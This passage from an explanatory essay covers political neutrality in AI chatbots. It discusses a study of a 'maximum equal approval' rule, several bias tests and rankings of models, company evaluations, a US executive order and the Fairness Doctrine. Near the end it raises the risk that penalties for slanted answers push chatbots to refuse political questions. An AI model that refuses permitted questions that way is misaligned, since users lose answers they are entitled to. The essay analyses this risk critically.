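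The rule can choose an answer that fewer people approve of. Suppose A is replaced with a draft that 85 percent of supporters and 55 percent of opponents call fair. If the sides are the same size, 70 percent of people approve of this draft and only 59 percent approve of B. The rule still picks B, although its approval is 25 points lower among supporters and only 3 points higher among opponents. A developer would have to care a great deal about equality between the sides to accept that trade. Stray and colleagues allow that another balance, such as approval in proportion to each side's numbers, may sometimes be better.

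### What participants approved of

In a 2026 study, Stray and colleagues tried the rule on 20 disputed issues in American politics, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heated, and generated eight answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about reasonable disagreement.

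The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, gave their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The scores below show how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

| Answer | Average score, conservative side | Average score, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
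| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind won on more than three. It might have done worse if one side had distrusted AI more than the other, or had thought that GPT chose weak arguments for that side. Each side scored the balanced answer only 0.06 below the answer written for that side, which is a surprisingly small gap. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

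The drop in approval was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the answer favoring their side, because they objected to seeing the other side's case at all. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers: "There are not two sides of this coin". To someone who thinks a question is settled, a balanced answer takes a side because it treats the question as open.

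Only GPT wrote balanced answers, so the study can't show how well other models would do with the same instructions. Participants also judged single answers to a stranger's question. Their ratings show what they thought was fair, but not whether an answer changed their minds or helped either side.

### Who counts as a side

For each issue, Stray and colleagues chose one question to divide people into two sides, and they favoured questions that pollsters had often asked. The minimum wage question asked whether participants supported raising the federal minimum to $15 an hour. It gave no separate side to people who want Congress to index the wage to prices, which would end the drift in its value, or to people who want to abolish it. Both groups could still rate the answers, but the rule would count them only as supporters or opponents of $15. As with Gilens and Page's list of proposals, an issue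 that no pollster has asked about can't enter the measure.

The choice of participants matters too. One of the 20 issues was whether to relax child labour laws, but the researchers recruited through Prolific, a survey platform for adults, so no teenagers took part. People abroad also had no say on a carbon tax, although other countries' emissions affect them. An answer can win equal approval from two sides while ignoring people neither side considered. For example, landlords and sitting tenants might both approve of an account of the rent cap that omits people who hope to move to the city and can't find a flat.

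Stray and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute who deserves to count as a side. They suggest a statistical method that groups people by their opinions. If an answer has room for *k* sides, the method guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With two sides, a group needs half the population to be sure of a place. A group with 5 percent would be sure of a place only if the answer presented at least twenty sides, and hardly anyone would read an answer that long.

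Under this rule, a group has no weight until it gets a place, and then it has as much weight as a group many times larger. So the rule can protect a small minority that people already recognise as a side, but it does nothing for a grievance that has not become an issue.

### The case for a source that everyone trusts

Stray and colleagues cite a familiar objection from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating unequal parties equally reproduces the status quo. They offer three replies. Minorities often have less power, and seeking equal approval from each side gives them more weight than their numbers would. An AI system that openly favoured the weaker side would drive the other side away. The sides also often disagree about which of them is weaker.

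The first reply fails when the powerful are a minority. In the apartment building, equal approval would give the ten households with parking spaces as much weight as the twenty without. Tenants likewise outnumber landlords in many cities. The third reply is better, since a landlord who faces a hostile council and a tenant who fears eviction may each think the other has the power.

Stray and colleagues' main argument is the second reply, which depends on what neutrality is for. They borrow from mediation research the idea that neutrality keeps the trust of both sides. If conservatives and liberals each rely on their own chatbot, they may stop agreeing on basic information, which would make every other dispute harder to resolve. Stray and colleagues accept that some AI systems should argue for a cause, but they also want several that nearly everyone trusts, which they call "an essential public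 good".

Their results support this up to a point, since participants who approved of an answer also tended to say they trusted the model and would use it again. But each participant rated all these statements about a single answer, so the link may partly reflect a general liking for that answer. Measuring lasting trust would require observing what people do over months.

People can also trust an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to the other's misleading claims, which would push the winning answer towards accuracy, but they present this as a hypothesis for future research. The hypothesis is more plausible for errors that help one side than for errors both sides share.

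### How other tests rank the models

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested six models with political questions that researchers had designed. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the models gave 30-word answers and a reporter scored them. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that made only a left-leaning case:

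| Model | Left-leaning case only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 percent of its answers, so a model can fit two sides into 30 words. But the limit leaves little room for the qualifications a normal answer would include, and another scorer might have classified some answers differently. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method "doesn't hold up". The result for Arya shows how a single measure can mislead, since the same chatbot rated Republicans far above Democrats in the Brookings quizzes.

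Grok's ranking depends heavily on the method. In 2025, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer showed models' answers to a representative sample of Americans and asked which way each answer leaned. Hall reports that, on average, people judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. In the study by Stray and colleagues, a later version of Grok had the smallest average gap in approval of the five ordinary models, but its answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and more to conservatives on deportation. Someone who asks about only one issue doesn't benefit from an opposite slant on another.

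The usual left–right scale can also hide a bias. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a political questionnaire, then asked several chatbots which party each voter should choose. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that the chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

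Averaging these recommendations on a left-right scale might show little bias, because the favoured parties partly offset each other, but supporters of Venstre would still have reason to complain. Venstre and the Conservatives are among Denmark's oldest parties, so the chatbots were not simply favouring established ones. The researchers could not tell why a chatbot recommended one party over another. Because they used fictitious voters, they also could not measure any effect on the election Denmark had just held.

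### What companies measure and what the government wants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias, but the tests measure different things. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tests for objectivity, and the most common faults it reports are personal opinions, one-sided coverage and language that inflames the user. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Stray and colleagues likewise found that people approved less of answers to charged questions.

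OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because the total includes responses about recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones.

Anthropic aims for what it calls even-handedness. Its test gives a model pairs of requests from opposing sides and compares the quality of the two answers. A model that wrote equally good flyers for and against the rent cap could do well, although neither flyer would be balanced. The test therefore comes close to uniform neutrality. Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing views. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 led the 2025 results with 46 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28 percent.

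Hall mainly objects that both companies used their own models as graders. In his research with Westwood and Grimmer, models' ratings of political slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic checked a sample of its results with GPT-5 as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, given the same instructions, disagreed about whether some pairs of answers were balanced, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether the answers matched in substance and presentation.

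In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Stray and colleagues describe as requiring "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Late that year, Hall objected that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. That danger is greater because the government is a party to many political disputes. For example, officials who enforce mass deportations have an interest in what counts as a neutral answer about deportation.

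### The Fairness Doctrine

American regulators have required balance before. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views on them. Part of the justification was that frequencies were scarce, so regulators could not rely on competition to bring every relevant argument to the public. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987, partly because it thought new technology had given Americans plenty of sources.

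Hall notes that many people believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects. Reporting on a dispute might require a station to give airtime to everyone involved, while ignoring it carried little risk if regulators seldom enforced the duty to cover issues. If enough stations avoided disputes for this reason, a rule meant to widen debate would have caused agenda exclusion.

Adding a second paragraph to a chatbot's answer costs a developer almost nothing, so a developer has less reason to worry about length than a station has to worry about airtime. But a developer who faces penalties for slanted answers and none for refusals has a similar reason to keep its chatbot silent. Maximum equal approval partly guards against this, because a balanced answer that people on both sides prefer to a refusal will eliminate the refusal in the first step, as draft B eliminated draft C.

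Hall's broader criticism is that neutrality "prioritizes the status quo" and may suppress ideas that challenge prevailing norms. The essay gives no example and also reports the opposite complaint, that neutrality gives equal time to fringe views. Both complaints can be true, because a fringe group with a spokesman and a position on a recognised controversy could ask for airtime, while people whose grievance nobody yet called a controversy had nothing to demand a reply to.

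A chatbot has one advantage here because the user chooses the subject. Springdale's school administrators could have asked one about their grievance in private, long before the town would have discussed it. But a balanced answer would have needed a case for the other side. With no public debate to draw on, the chatbot would probably have built that case from the customs that had kept the administrators quiet.
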